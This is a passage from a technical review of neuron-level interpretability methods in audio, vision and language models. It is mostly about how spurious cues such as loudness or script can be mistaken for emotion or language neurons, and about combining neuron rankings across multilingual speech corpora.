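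| Shuffled labels | The selector found a chance pattern | A neuron for anything that accompanies the label |
| Values from similar inputs | The neurons only supply a constant signal | A neuron for a cue that varies with the concept |
| Pairs of inputs that differ only in the concept | Cues that both inputs share, such as speaker and wording | Cues that change along with the concept, such as loudness |
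| Inputs matched for loudness or length | The matched cue | Cues that nobody measured |

One random draw may be a poor comparison, because some random sets do unusual damage. *Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons* (2026) used five random sets per label and tested whether the chosen set looked like a sixth. A standard test of this kind computes

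$$t = \frac{T - \bar T}{s\,\sqrt{1 + 1/M}}$$

where $T$ is the chosen set's score, $\bar T$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the random sets' scores, and $M$ is the number of random sets. With five sets, the chosen one has to lie about three standard deviations from the random mean to be significant at the 5% level in a two-sided test. In the study, 42 of 72 labels passed after a correction for multiple testing. The random neurons came from all layers, however. If the chosen ones cluster in a few layers, some of their advantage may be due to the layers.

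Gemma 3 4B has 348,160 neurons, so a pattern with a one-in-a-thousand probability of appearing in any given neuron should turn up in about 348 of them by chance. Rerunning the selector on shuffled labels shows how many neurons to expect it to pick by chance alone.

Random labels can also reveal when a classifier is memorising words. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, gave each word a random label and subtracted each classifier's accuracy on these labels from its accuracy on real grammatical ones. The more accurate of their two classifiers had the smaller difference, so more of its accuracy came from memorisation. In some cases it was more accurate with the neurons a ranking put last than the other classifier was with those ranked first. High accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the ranking found the right neurons.

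Shuffling the labels breaks the link between a label and everything that accompanies it. A loudness neuron and a real anger neuron both lose their margin for anger when the labels are random, so this control can't distinguish them.

To tell whether neurons carry a concept, researchers need inputs that differ in the concept and as little else as possible. Huang and colleagues give the example of the prompt "The year after 2023 is". If some neurons carry the year, overwriting them with their values from the same prompt about the year 2000 should make the model answer 2001. They tested GPT-2 XL on tasks such as converting units, changing the tense of a verb and naming a country's capital. On most tasks, overwriting neurons that GPT-4 had described as responding to the relevant concept produced the right change about as rarely as overwriting random neurons. Overwriting neurons whose activity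 closely followed the relevant words worked much better. In the first layer, the top 20% of these neurons accounted for 80% of the effect, but that is still hundreds of neurons, and no single neuron changed the answer.

Peng and Nuchged (2026), in *Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models*, built such pairs for emotional speech. Both recordings have the same speaker and the same words but express different emotions. The researchers copied part of the model's internal state from one recording to the other and counted how often the answer changed to the other recording's emotion. (They worked with directions in the state $h$, not with MLP neurons.)

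An angry recording is usually louder than a sad one by the same speaker, so these pairs don't rule out loudness. Peng and Nuchged therefore also measured acoustic properties of each clip and removed from the chosen directions whatever those properties could predict. They could still read the emotion from the remainder. This method accounts only for the measured properties. It can also remove too much, because people often express anger by speaking loudly, and a neuron that responds to angry loudness loses a genuine part of its signal. Anger and happiness, which are both energetic, also share relatively many neurons in the audio model that *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) examined.

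### Changing the cue and keeping the concept

A researcher who suspects a particular cue can change it directly while keeping the concept the same. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) did this with language neurons in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*. They selected low-entropy neurons twice, once using sentences in their usual script and once using the same sentences in Latin letters. For most languages, the overlap between the two lists was below 0.3. The lists for text in Latin letters also shared almost no neurons with the English list.

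They also shuffled the words within each sentence, which keeps the script and vocabulary but destroys the grammar. For Chinese, Thai and other languages with distinctive scripts, the overlap with the original list of neurons often exceeded 0.7. So the selector is fairly stable when the script and vocabulary stay the same, and many of the "Hindi neurons" it finds are probably neurons for the Devanagari script.

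Verma and colleagues conclude that the neurons that survive such changes matter most when the model generates text. Their results for Llama-3.2-1B support this for word order but contradict it for script. Zeroing the neurons that survived shuffling multiplied the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) on Hindi by 2.79, compared with 1.08 for neurons found only in the unshuffled text. In the script test, the researchers replaced neurons' values with averages from the other language. Doing this to neurons found in both scripts changed perplexity by only 5%. Doing it to neurons found only in the usual script raised perplexity by 50% on English and cut it by 69% on Hindi, where the model had switched to writing English. A neuron that is spurious for a language can therefore still have a large effect on what the model writes.

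Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, did the reverse by adding the cue where the concept was absent. They took the 100 sparse autoencoder features whose activation differed most between step-by-step reasoning and other text, then inserted a few of the words that most activated each feature into text without reasoning. This activated between 45% and 90% of the features across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset.

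For each remaining feature, a language model wrote counterexamples, either texts that activated the feature without containing reasoning or paraphrases of reasoning that failed to activate it. No feature met all the criteria. The criteria were strict, since the researchers inserted the words in several ways and counted the strongest response, so a feature that failed may still track reasoning to some extent.

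Ma and colleagues also give a reason why autoencoders might favour cues. An autoencoder with an L1 penalty describes the model's state $h$ by the weights $z$ that minimise

$$\lVert h - Wz \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

where the columns of $W$ are its features. If the features are perpendicular and of length one, the penalty sets every component smaller than $\lambda/2$ to zero and shrinks the others by $\lambda/2$. Suppose a word like "wait" always adds a component of size 1, while the reasoning itself adds a signal of the same total size, spread over 100 directions at about 0.1 each. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the component for "wait" shrinks to 0.75. By the paper's formula, at most about 1.4% of the reasoning signal survives, measured by its squared size. The autoencoder keeps the cue and loses most of the reasoning, even though both were equally strong.

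### Experiments in which the false cue is known

Researchers can check their methods against a known answer by planting a cue in the training data. *Cluster Paths* (2025) trained an image classifier on cats that usually had a red patch and dogs that usually had a blue one. Its method groups images by the clusters of activations they pass through from layer to layer, so it doesn't identify single neurons. On test images with the usual patches, the groups had a purity of 0.96, meaning that nearly all the images in a group were of the same class. When the patches no longer matched the animals, the groups still reflected the patches, and purity fell to 0.54, near the minimum of 0.5 for two equally common classes.

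A language model trained on a benchmark's own questions can score well without the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. *Establishing Trustworthy LLM Evaluation via Shortcut Neuron Analysis* (2025) deliberately contaminates models in this way, then overwrites the suspected shortcut neurons with their values from the original model. If these are the right neurons, the contaminated model's score should fall to about that of the original model, while a model trained on unrelated data should keep its score after the same overwriting. The second requirement rules out neurons whose overwriting would damage any model.

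A short list of neurons may not contain the whole shortcut. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) used image datasets with known false cues and found that no single layer was responsible for the shortcut. Earlier layers contributed more to encoding the cue, while later layers contributed more to losing the object's own features.

Simulated data allow an even cleaner check, because the importance of every concept is known exactly. *ICON decomposition* (2026) included concepts that had no influence on the model's activations but had a correlation of up to 0.6 with one that did. Methods that score one concept at a time assigned importance to these concepts, and assigned more as the correlation grew. Suppose a neuron has a correlation of 0.9 with loudness, and loudness has a correlation of 0.6 with anger. If the neuron has no other connection to anger, its correlation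 with anger is $0.9 \times 0.6 = 0.54$. That would look like a strong finding, but the correlation falls to zero once loudness is held constant.

ICON avoids most of this error by scoring the concepts together. The selectors for emotion neurons compare emotion labels only with one another, so they can't make this correction. A joint method would first need labels or measurements of loudness.

### Core and spurious units in vision

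Vision researchers had sorted units into genuine and spurious ones several years earlier. In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) call a visual feature core if it is always part of the object and spurious if it only tends to appear with the object, like the fingers in pictures of a band-aid. They studied the 2,048 units in the second-to-last layer of an image classifier trained to resist small disturbances. For each of 232 classes, they picked the five units that contributed most, measuring contribution as a unit's average activation times its weight for that class.

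Five workers then looked at the images that activated each unit most, with the active area highlighted, and decided whether that area was part of the main object. By majority vote, 160 of the 1,160 pairs of class and unit were spurious, including all five units for each of space bars, miniskirts and seat belts. The researchers had chosen classes on which models do especially well or badly, but this seems to have made little difference to the spurious share, which was 14% for these classes and 12% when *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) covered the other 768.

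Whether a unit is spurious depends on the class. A unit that responds to water is spurious for "drake", a kind of duck, but could be core for "lakeside". Similarly, a loudness neuron is spurious for anger but genuine for loudness.

A vote on what a unit shows doesn't establish that a model relies on that feature. Singla and Feizi tested this by adding noise to the highlighted areas and measuring the accuracy of a standard classifier, a different network from the one whose units they had labelled. Without noise, it recognised 95.4% of the drakes. Noise on any of the spurious areas, such as the water, lowered accuracy by at least 41.5 points, compared with at most 4.6 points for any of the core areas, such as the bird's head.

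This approach works because people can see a false cue in a picture. Singla and Feizi note that it may miss cues that have no location in the image, and most cues in speech are like this. Highlighted audio would show when a neuron is active, but a listener would still have to judge whether the neuron was responding to anger, volume or the microphone.

Later methods are designed to work without the human vote. *NeuronTune* (2025) compares each neuron's activations on correct and incorrect predictions and suppresses neurons that seem to cause errors. Singla and Feizi had already objected that relying on errors fails when the false cue is nearly always present, because the model then gets nearly everything right and its errors can't be used to identify the cue. The emotion studies, which log only correct answers, are vulnerable to the same problem.

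*Suppressing Forgery-Specific Shortcuts for Generalizable Deepfake Detection* (2026) measures how much each neuron in a fake-image detector influences the verdict and how strongly the neuron responds to the method used to make the fake. It treats neurons that score high on both measures as shortcuts and suppresses them when the detector runs. This approach requires labels for the forgery method, so it works only for cues that someone has already thought of.

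*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes an image model that relied on graffiti to recognise freight cars. Switching off a single graffiti feature reduced this reliance with little loss of overall accuracy. The feature came from decomposing the model's activations, so it isn't a neuron in the usual sense.

### What a neuron encodes and what the model uses

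A neuron can carry information about a concept without the model using that information. Antverg and Belinkov separated neurons that carry information from neurons whose information the model uses, in a multilingual version of BERT. They treated each of the 768 coordinates of a word's vector in a given layer as a neuron, and they studied grammatical concepts such as tense and gender. They counted an intervention on the neurons as successful if the model predicted the same word with a different grammatical value, such as "made" instead of "makes".

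Zeroing rarely achieved this. In the second layer, they could usually zero about 400 of the 768 neurons without affecting the output. They had more success with an intervention that moves each neuron toward its typical value for the other grammatical category:

$$h_n \leftarrow h_n + \alpha_n\,\big(q_n(z') - q_n(z)\big)$$

Here $q_n(z)$ is the neuron's average for words with the original value $z$, $q_n(z')$ is its average for the new value, and $\alpha_n$ is larger for neurons higher in the ranking. For Spanish gender, shifting 50 neurons produced the right word with the wrong gender in 37% of cases, while zeroing 50 neurons from the same ranking never did. A group of neurons that seems useless when zeroed may therefore still influence the concept.

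However, the shifts were large. The top neuron moved by eight times the average difference between the two categories, and smaller shifts had less effect. The result shows that the model can respond to changes in these neurons, but it's weaker evidence that the model relies on the ordinary differences between masculine and feminine words.

Ranking neurons by the difference in their averages usually did worse than the other two methods when a classifier had to read the concept from the neurons. But when the researchers shifted the neurons instead, this ranking usually let them change the concept more often and with fewer neurons.

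Speech models leave much of their information about emotion unused. Peng and Nuchged tested five systems on two collections of emotional speech with four emotions each. The systems answered correctly 47% of the time on average, while a linear classifier that read their internal state at the moment of answering was correct 75% of the time. Correcting for each system's general preference for certain answers helped in every case, so some of the loss comes from bias in the final choice. In one system, Phi-4-MM, most of the information about emotion in the internal state never reached the scores for the four answers. Even the best reweighting of those scores was correct only 35% of the time, compared with 72% for the full state.

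The researchers then looked for emotion directions outside the part of the state that directly sets the answer scores. These directions predicted emotion in speakers the classifier had not trained on, so they would pass a transfer test. But copying them from one recording to its matched partner usually had little effect on the answer.

*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) reports a more extreme case from a study of how language models explain their own answers. The researchers could use the model's activations to recover which answer option a cue had pointed to, with an $R^2$ above 0.9, where 1 is perfect. But changing the activations along the direction they used for this affected the model's explanation no more than changing them along a comparison direction that carried no information about the cue.

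## Choosing neurons from several datasets at once

If the neurons chosen on one corpus depend partly on its actors, microphones or labels, one remedy is to choose neurons using several corpora together. Zhao and colleagues proposed this in their three-corpus study of January 2026 but didn't test it. They tested it in their multilingual study of August 2026, using speech in twelve languages. Averaging each neuron's scores over eight corpora gave masks that clearly beat every single-corpus mask in two of the four models and roughly matched the best one in the other two. Keeping only neurons that were selected on every corpus mostly worked much worse.

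### The twelve-language study

Zhao and colleagues chose neurons using one corpus each for Amharic, Moroccan Arabic, Bengali, English (MSP-Podcast), Italian, Mandarin, Polish and Urdu, and used French, German, Persian and Russian only for testing. As in the January study, they used ConAct to pick the top 0.5% of neurons for each of five emotions.

The lists for single languages barely overlapped, with a maximum overlap of 0.16, but the full rankings agreed somewhat better. Their rank correlations were mostly between 0.10 and 0.25 in Audio Flamingo 3 and Kimi-Audio, and reached about 0.6 in MiniCPM-o-4.5. A mask keeps only one neuron in 200, so a small change in a neuron's score can drop it from the list.

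Using more clips from the same language didn't solve the problem. The effect of the masks levelled off at about 50 clips per emotion in both English and Mandarin. The published curves cover only these two corpora, so more clips might still help in the others.

Some conditions had far fewer than 50 clips. MiniCPM-o-4.5 correctly classified only 36 fearful clips across all eight languages, and none in Arabic or Polish, so its results for fear are weak evidence.

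### Three ways to combine the scores

Two of the three rules first put the scores from different languages on a common scale. For each language $\ell$, they subtract the language's average score from each neuron's score and divide by the standard deviation, which gives $\tilde s^{(\ell)}$.

Overlap Fusion ranks a neuron by its weakest score in any language:

$$s^{\text{overlap}} = \min_{\ell}\, \tilde s^{(\ell)}$$

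It also requires the neuron to prefer the same emotion everywhere.

CR-Fusion, short for consistency-regularised fusion, takes the mean over languages and subtracts a penalty for disagreement:

$$s^{\text{CR}} = \mu - \lambda\,\sigma$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the neuron's scores across the languages, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The main results use $\lambda = 0.3$.

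Here is how four invented neurons fare under these rules, with three languages:

| Neuron | Scores | Weakest | Mean | CR, λ = 0.3 | CR, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| B | 6, 1, 2 | 1 | 3 | 2.35 | 0.84 |
| C | 6, 4, 2 | 2 | 4 | 3.51 | 2.37 |
| D | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A and B have the same mean score, but a small penalty separates them. C's scores vary a lot, but their high average still puts it first at $\lambda = 0.3$. At $\lambda = 1$, C falls behind A, and B falls behind D, which is weak in every language.

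Joint Fusion skips the separate scores. It adds up the raw counts from all languages and computes a single activation probability per emotion:

$$P^{(e)} = \frac{\sum_\ell K^{(\ell,e)}}{\sum_\ell T^{(\ell,e)}}$$

where $K$ is the number of token positions at which the neuron's gate value is positive and $T$ is the number of all positions. ConAct then runs on these pooled probabilities as if they came from one corpus. Languages with longer clips count for more, since they supply more positions.

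Pooling the counts can also make a neuron look selective for an emotion when its activity depends only on language. Suppose a neuron is active at 60% of positions in English and 20% in Arabic, whatever the emotion. If English and Arabic each supply half of the positions for anger, happiness, sadness and neutral, the pooled probability for each of these is 0.40. If the model got no fearful Arabic clips right, all the fearful positions are English and the probability for fear is 0.60. The neuron then has a margin of 0.20 for fear, although its margin is zero in each language. CR-Fusion avoids this error because it compares emotions within each language before combining the results.

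### How the combined masks performed

The table gives self-cross gaps under deactivation, averaged over all twelve languages. The averages for the single-language masks and the counts in the last column come from the paper's detailed results.

| Model | Average single-language mask | Best single-language mask | Overlap | Joint | CR-Fusion | Languages where CR-Fusion beats the best single mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
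| Audio Flamingo 3 | −3.8 | −5.83 (English) | −9.72 | −9.33 | −9.92 | 12 of 12 |
| Kimi-Audio | −9.7 | −13.66 (Urdu) | −7.18 | −16.98 | −17.60 | 12 of 12 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | −4.2 | −7.64 (Mandarin) | −4.71 | −6.26 | −8.03 | 7 of 12 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | −3.6 | −6.99 (English) | +0.58 | −6.05 | −7.07 | 5 of 12 |

In Audio Flamingo 3 and Kimi-Audio, CR-Fusion beats the English mask by about four points and is ahead in every language. In the other two models, its advantage is too small to mean much. Its 0.08-point lead in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B depends entirely on German, where CR-Fusion's gap is −10.75 and the English mask's is −5.66. Without German, the English mask is ahead by 0.4 points.

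The four held-out languages are the cleaner test, because CR-Fusion used no clips from them. On these languages, CR-Fusion's gap in Audio Flamingo 3 is −9.93, compared with −5.64 for the best single mask. The corresponding gaps are −19.31 and −15.02 in Kimi-Audio, and −7.86 and −6.77 in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B. In MiniCPM-o-4.5 there is practically no difference, at −9.51 and −9.47.

The best single mask is a rather strict baseline for CR-Fusion, because finding it requires testing all eight masks, and it differs between models. Picking one language in advance would on average give the result in the second column. CR-Fusion achieves roughly twice that or more in all four models.

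Qwen2.5-Omni-7B shows the same pattern by this measure. Its English, Mandarin and Amharic masks have average gaps below −6, while the other five lie between −0.1 and −3.2. CR-Fusion weights all eight corpora equally, so the five poor sources probably dilute the three good ones. Giving more weight to corpora that transfer well might improve the mask, but the study did not test this.

On the eight languages used for selection, CR-Fusion has a stronger effect than the mask made from that language alone in 29 of 32 cases. A corpus's own mask might be expected to have the stronger effect, because it can include neurons that matter only in that corpus. Perhaps many of these neurons respond to features of the corpus that the model doesn't use when it names the emotion. Another possible explanation is that the single-corpus masks are noisier, since they are based on 50 clips per emotion instead of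 up to 400.

Overlap Fusion is the weakest of the three rules in every model except Audio Flamingo 3, and in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B it harms the other emotions slightly more than the matching one. Its success in Audio Flamingo 3 is puzzling, because agreement between the lists for different languages isn't unusually high in that model. That success also doesn't extend to steering, where the gap is only +1.98, compared with +4.45 for CR-Fusion.

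Steering results otherwise resemble those for deactivation, but not in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B. CR-Fusion's average gap is larger than the best single mask's in Audio Flamingo 3 (+4.45 vs. +3.39), Kimi-Audio (+6.95 vs. +5.44) and MiniCPM-o-4.5 (+6.14 vs. +5.26). In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, the Mandarin mask (+3.78) and Joint Fusion (+3.77) both have larger gaps than CR-Fusion (+3.47). The Mandarin mask also leads CR-Fusion on the held-out languages (+3.97 vs. +3.64).

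### Why averaging helps

In the variance model, $b$ is the part of an emotion's effect that all languages share, and $\gamma$ is the part specific to one language. The invariant share is the fraction of the emotion-related variance that comes from $b$. It is 0.30 in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, 0.43 in Audio Flamingo 3, 0.52 in Kimi-Audio and 0.59 in MiniCPM-o-4.5.

Averaging over languages keeps $b$ and shrinks $\gamma$. If the language-specific parts are unrelated to each other, the average of $L$ of them has a variance of $\sigma_\gamma^2/L$. The shared portion of the variation in the averaged scores is then

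$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2+\sigma_\gamma^2/L}$$

Based on the study's estimates, using eight languages raises it from 0.30 to 0.78 in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, from 0.43 to 0.86 in Audio Flamingo 3, from 0.52 to 0.90 in Kimi-Audio and from 0.59 to 0.92 in MiniCPM-o-4.5. Adding more clips in one language would not change either variance.

This explains why combining corpora should help, but not how much it helps each model. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B has the most to gain by this formula, but Zhao and colleagues suggest that it gains little because it has little shared structure to find. Four models are too few to test either explanation well, and Zhao and colleagues decline to use the invariant share as a predictor. MiniCPM-o-4.5 has the highest share and one of the smallest gains over the best single mask.

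The shares themselves are rough. They describe neurons that scored well on the pooled data, which favours neurons with a large shared effect, so the share is probably lower among neurons chosen on one corpus. The correction for sampling noise could push the estimate in the other direction. It treats every token position as an independent observation, with a variance of

$$v = \frac{P(1-P)}{T}$$

Positions within a clip are surely not independent, since they share the same speaker, sentence and mood. The paper estimates that noise makes up 13% to 22% of the raw variation in $\gamma$. If the true noise were three times as large, the invariant share in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B would rise from 0.30 to between 0.36 and 0.46.

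The researchers also fitted the variance model, reconstructed each neuron's shared emotion profile from it and ran ConAct on those profiles. The resulting masks had a Jaccard overlap of 0.98 with the Joint masks in Audio Flamingo 3 and Kimi-Audio, so the two methods are nearly the same when every language has clips for every emotion. The overlap falls to 0.41 in MiniCPM-o-4.5 and 0.63 in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, where some combinations of language and emotion are missing. These are also the two models in which Joint Fusion does worse than the best single mask under deactivation. The paper attributes the worse results to the languages with the most data dominating the counts, but missing combinations could have a similar effect, as with the invented fear neuron above.

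### Why the best penalty is close to zero

The results suggest that CR-Fusion works because of the averaging, rather than because it favours consistent neurons, as its name implies. In all four models, its effect is strongest when the penalty $\lambda$ is small, drops sharply beyond $\lambda = 1$ and is close to that of random neurons by $\lambda = 3$.

The paper gives a statistical reason for this. If a neuron's scores in different languages follow a bell curve, its score should exceed $\mu - \lambda\sigma$ in 50% of new languages for $\lambda = 0$, 62% for $\lambda = 0.3$ and 84% for $\lambda = 1$. A large penalty therefore suits someone who wants a mask that rarely fails. But the study evaluates masks by their average effect over languages, and the best guide to that is each neuron's average score.

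A strong penalty can also discard stable neurons. A neuron's scores vary partly because some languages supply few positions and so give noisy estimates, and the penalty treats this noise as inconsistency. High scores also tend to vary more than low ones, so a strong penalty fills the mask with neurons like D in the example, which are equally weak everywhere.

With eight languages, one can work out how much agreement each penalty requires. Suppose a neuron has the same high score $h$ for anger in $k$ of the languages and a score of zero in the rest. Its mean is $hk/8$ and its standard deviation is $h\sqrt{k(8-k)}/8$, so its combined score is positive only if

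$$\lambda < \sqrt{\frac{k}{8-k}}$$

A neuron must prefer anger in at least one language at $\lambda = 0.3$, five at $\lambda = 1$, seven at $\lambda = 2$, and all eight at $\lambda = 3$ to rank above a neuron that shows no preference for anger in any language. Because the lists for two languages have so few neurons in common, hardly any strong neurons can pass the stricter settings, and the mask must include weak ones to reach its fixed size.

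Overlap Fusion is even stricter. If each neuron were assigned one of the five emotions at random in every language, it would be assigned anger in all eight with probability $(1/5)^8$, or one in 390,625, while the mask needs one neuron in 200. Real neurons are assigned the same emotion in all eight languages far more often than that, but evidently not often enough to fill the mask in most of the models.

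It's unclear whether the small penalty helps. The paper's tables don't include the plain mean without the penalty, so the advantage of CR-Fusion over Joint Fusion could come from the penalty, from giving each language equal weight or from comparing emotions within each language. The researchers also chose $\lambda = 0.3$ after looking at results that included the held-out languages. This probably matters little, because they chose only one number and small penalties gave similar results.

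### What the corpora have in common

Averaging over corpora weakens cues that vary between them, such as a microphone, an actor or a favourite phrase, but it can't remove a cue that accompanies the emotion in every corpus. If angry speech is louder in all eight corpora, a neuron that responds to loudness will score well on each and end up in the combined mask.

The model's output is another such constant, because the selector uses only correctly classified clips. A neuron that activates whenever the model is about to output "anger" would therefore be among the most consistent anger neurons.

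Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Across Speech and Faces*, provide a useful comparison. They chose one set of neurons on podcast speech and another on photographs of faces, using the same five emotions, and then tried each set on the other task. A photograph has no loudness, so a shared effect can't come from the sound. These are the self-cross gaps under deactivation:

| Model | Speech: speech neurons | Speech: face neurons | Faces: face neurons | Faces: speech neurons |
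|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | −16.30 | −9.37 | −28.33 | −18.93 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | −7.00 | −4.87 | −11.16 | −5.06 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | −13.47 | −8.43 | −10.65 | −6.47 |

The transferred neurons have 45% to 70% of the effect of the task's own neurons. So a large part of what emotion neurons do in these models is unrelated to acoustics. This is good evidence that loudness doesn't explain that part, but it is equally consistent with neurons that represent anger in general and neurons that represent the answer "anger". According to the paper, the neurons in late layers may partly encode the choice of category.

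The clips the selector leaves out could be used to distinguish a neuron for the answer "anger" from one that responds to angry speech itself. When the model wrongly labels a sad clip "anger", the answer neuron should be as active as on a correctly labelled angry clip. The speech neuron should be less active, unless the sad clip happens to sound angry. The models have already classified these clips, so the test would need only the neurons' activations on them.

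### Leaving out one language

To test whether one or two corpora account for CR-Fusion's success, the researchers left out each of the eight in turn, chose the neurons again and measured the change in the gap on all twelve languages, averaged over the models. No single corpus was responsible. Leaving one out generally made deactivation somewhat less effective, including for the low-resource languages (Amharic, Moroccan Arabic, Bengali and Urdu), and the size of the change depended on the test language. Steering showed the same pattern with smaller changes.

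An average over seven corpora should be a little worse than one over eight even if the corpora are interchangeable. By the formula above, the shared portion falls from 0.78 to 0.75 in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B and from 0.90 to 0.88 in Kimi-Audio. So the loss doesn't by itself show that each language contributes something the others don't, though Zhao and colleagues take it as evidence of this. To show that Urdu contributes something special, one would have to replace it with an additional corpus in one of the other languages and see whether the loss remains. Plotting the results for one to eight corpora would also show how many are worth collecting.

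### Language and corpus

The study's main weakness is that each language has only one corpus, so the effects of language and corpus can't be separated. Zhao and colleagues compared the language-specific parts of the emotion effects and found that whether the speech was acted or natural explained their similarities at least as well as how closely the languages are related.

The averaging formula relies on the corpora's peculiarities being unrelated, so that they cancel out. If several corpora contain acted speech, whatever is typical of acting stays in the average. A mask made mostly from acted corpora could then work well on a new acted corpus in an unfamiliar language but less well on natural speech in a familiar one.

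The results for the best single masks show how hard it is to separate the explanations. In three of the four models, the best mask under deactivation comes from English or Mandarin. Both corpora contain natural speech, which is perhaps more varied. But English and Mandarin are the languages that all four models officially support, so the models may instead understand the clips better.

The cleanest remedy would be to choose neurons on several corpora in one language together, but nobody seems to have published a test of this. The January study's three English corpora would suit one because they have four emotions in common, but the study chose neurons on each separately. One could choose neurons on IEMOCAP and MELD together and deactivate them on MSP-Podcast, using the same number of clips and neurons as for a mask from IEMOCAP alone. The gain might be modest with only two source corpora.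 If corpora in one language differ as much as those in the multilingual study, the shared portion in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B would rise from 0.30 to 0.47 by the formula.

Some evidence from text suggests that changing the dataset may be enough to replace most of the neurons. Maheswaran and Desarkar (2026), in *A Unified View on Emotion Representation in Large Language Models*, looked for emotion neurons with several text datasets, including tweets, everyday dialogues and texts written by a language model. Each layer had roughly 100 to 200 emotion neurons, of which the datasets shared only about ten. If that figure is for pairs of datasets, the Jaccard overlap is between 0.03 and 0.05, no higher than between the languages in the speech study.

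In the same paper, emotion directions carried over much better. A direction combines all the coordinates of the model's internal state, and the researchers tested each one by using it to pick which of two texts expresses a given emotion. Directions from one dataset lost little accuracy on the others. As with hallucination detectors, the signal is more stable across datasets than the list of neurons that carry it.

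They also noticed that the datasets shared more neurons when the prompt included an instruction to identify the emotion than when it included no instruction. They suspect that the extra neurons respond to the instruction rather than the emotion. All eight speech corpora came with the same instruction, so the combined masks may also include such neurons, although a neuron that responds equally to the instruction on every clip would have no ConAct margin.

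### Emotion neurons in multilingual text encoders

Singh and colleagues looked for shared and language-specific neurons in XLM-R, a model pre-trained on text in 100 languages. They used a version trained to classify emotions in English sentences and tested it on Arabic, Dutch, Japanese and Slovenian. By "neurons" they mean the 768 coordinates of the sentence vector in the second-to-last layer, not MLP neurons. They call a neuron polyglot if its average standardised activation for an emotion is above 0.5 in all four languages, and monolingual if it is above 0.5 in only one.

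About 15% of the emotion-sensitive neurons were polyglot and 35% were monolingual. Slovenian had only 13 monolingual neurons, while Japanese had 98 and Arabic 111. Polyglot neurons were common for fear and joy and rarer for love.

These percentages make the languages look more different than they are. A polyglot neuron has to pass the threshold in all four languages, so a neuron with values of 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.45 doesn't count. Neurons that pass in two or three languages fall into neither group. When the researchers compared the average activations of all the neurons instead, the languages were very similar, with correlations of 0.94 between Dutch and Slovenian, 0.90 between Dutch and Japanese, and 0.77 between Arabic and Dutch.

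The multilingual speech study cites Singh and colleagues as showing that emotion neurons from one language fail to generalise, which is a stronger claim than their results support. But the high correlations they found are weak evidence that the model relies on the same neurons in every language. They didn't switch any neurons off, and their classifier isn't very accurate, with F1 scores between 0.35 and 0.44. Training it on English emotions may also have made its representations of the languages more similar in the layer they examined.

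### Combined selection outside emotion

Researchers who study safety neurons, which are active when a model handles harmful requests, also combine lists from several languages. They tend to use intersections. *Who Transfers Safety?* (2026) keeps the neurons that a language's list shares with the English one. *One Anchor for All* (2026) begins by intersecting the neurons for risky images with those for risky text within each language. It then intersects each language's set $S_\ell$ with the English set and merges the results:

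$$\bigcup_{\ell \neq \text{en}} \big(S_\ell \cap S_{\text{en}}\big) = S_{\text{en}} \cap \bigcup_{\ell \neq \text{en}} S_\ell$$

This is much more lenient than requiring agreement between all languages, because a neuron only has to be on the English list and one other. But a neuron missing from the English list can't qualify, even if it is on every other list. Averaging would usually rank that neuron above one found only in English and one other language. Requiring English may suit models trained mostly on English, though in the emotion study the best single source for Kimi-Audio was Urdu.

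Safety neurons also seem to follow language families more closely than emotion neurons do. *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (2026) reports an overlap of about 55% to 60% among French, Spanish and German, and 30% to 40% between Chinese and European languages. Neurons chosen on German also transferred better to French and Spanish than those chosen on Chinese did. The pattern may not be general, since *Sharing Matters* (2024) gave language models the same input in ten languages and found that similar languages don't always share more neurons.

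A strict intersection would be useless for hallucination neurons, since Cavus and colleagues found none that were selected on all three of their question sets. Vaddi and Vaddi recommend training a separate detector for each domain, with a router that picks one for each question. They didn't compare this with a single detector trained on all six domains. Such a detector would have to leave out neurons that signal errors in law but correct answers in ethics, because a neuron's weight can't have the right sign for both. It might do worse than the specialised detectors in their own domains but better on a seventh domain. To be useful in practice, CR-Fusion's masks would also need to work on data that wasn't used to select them.
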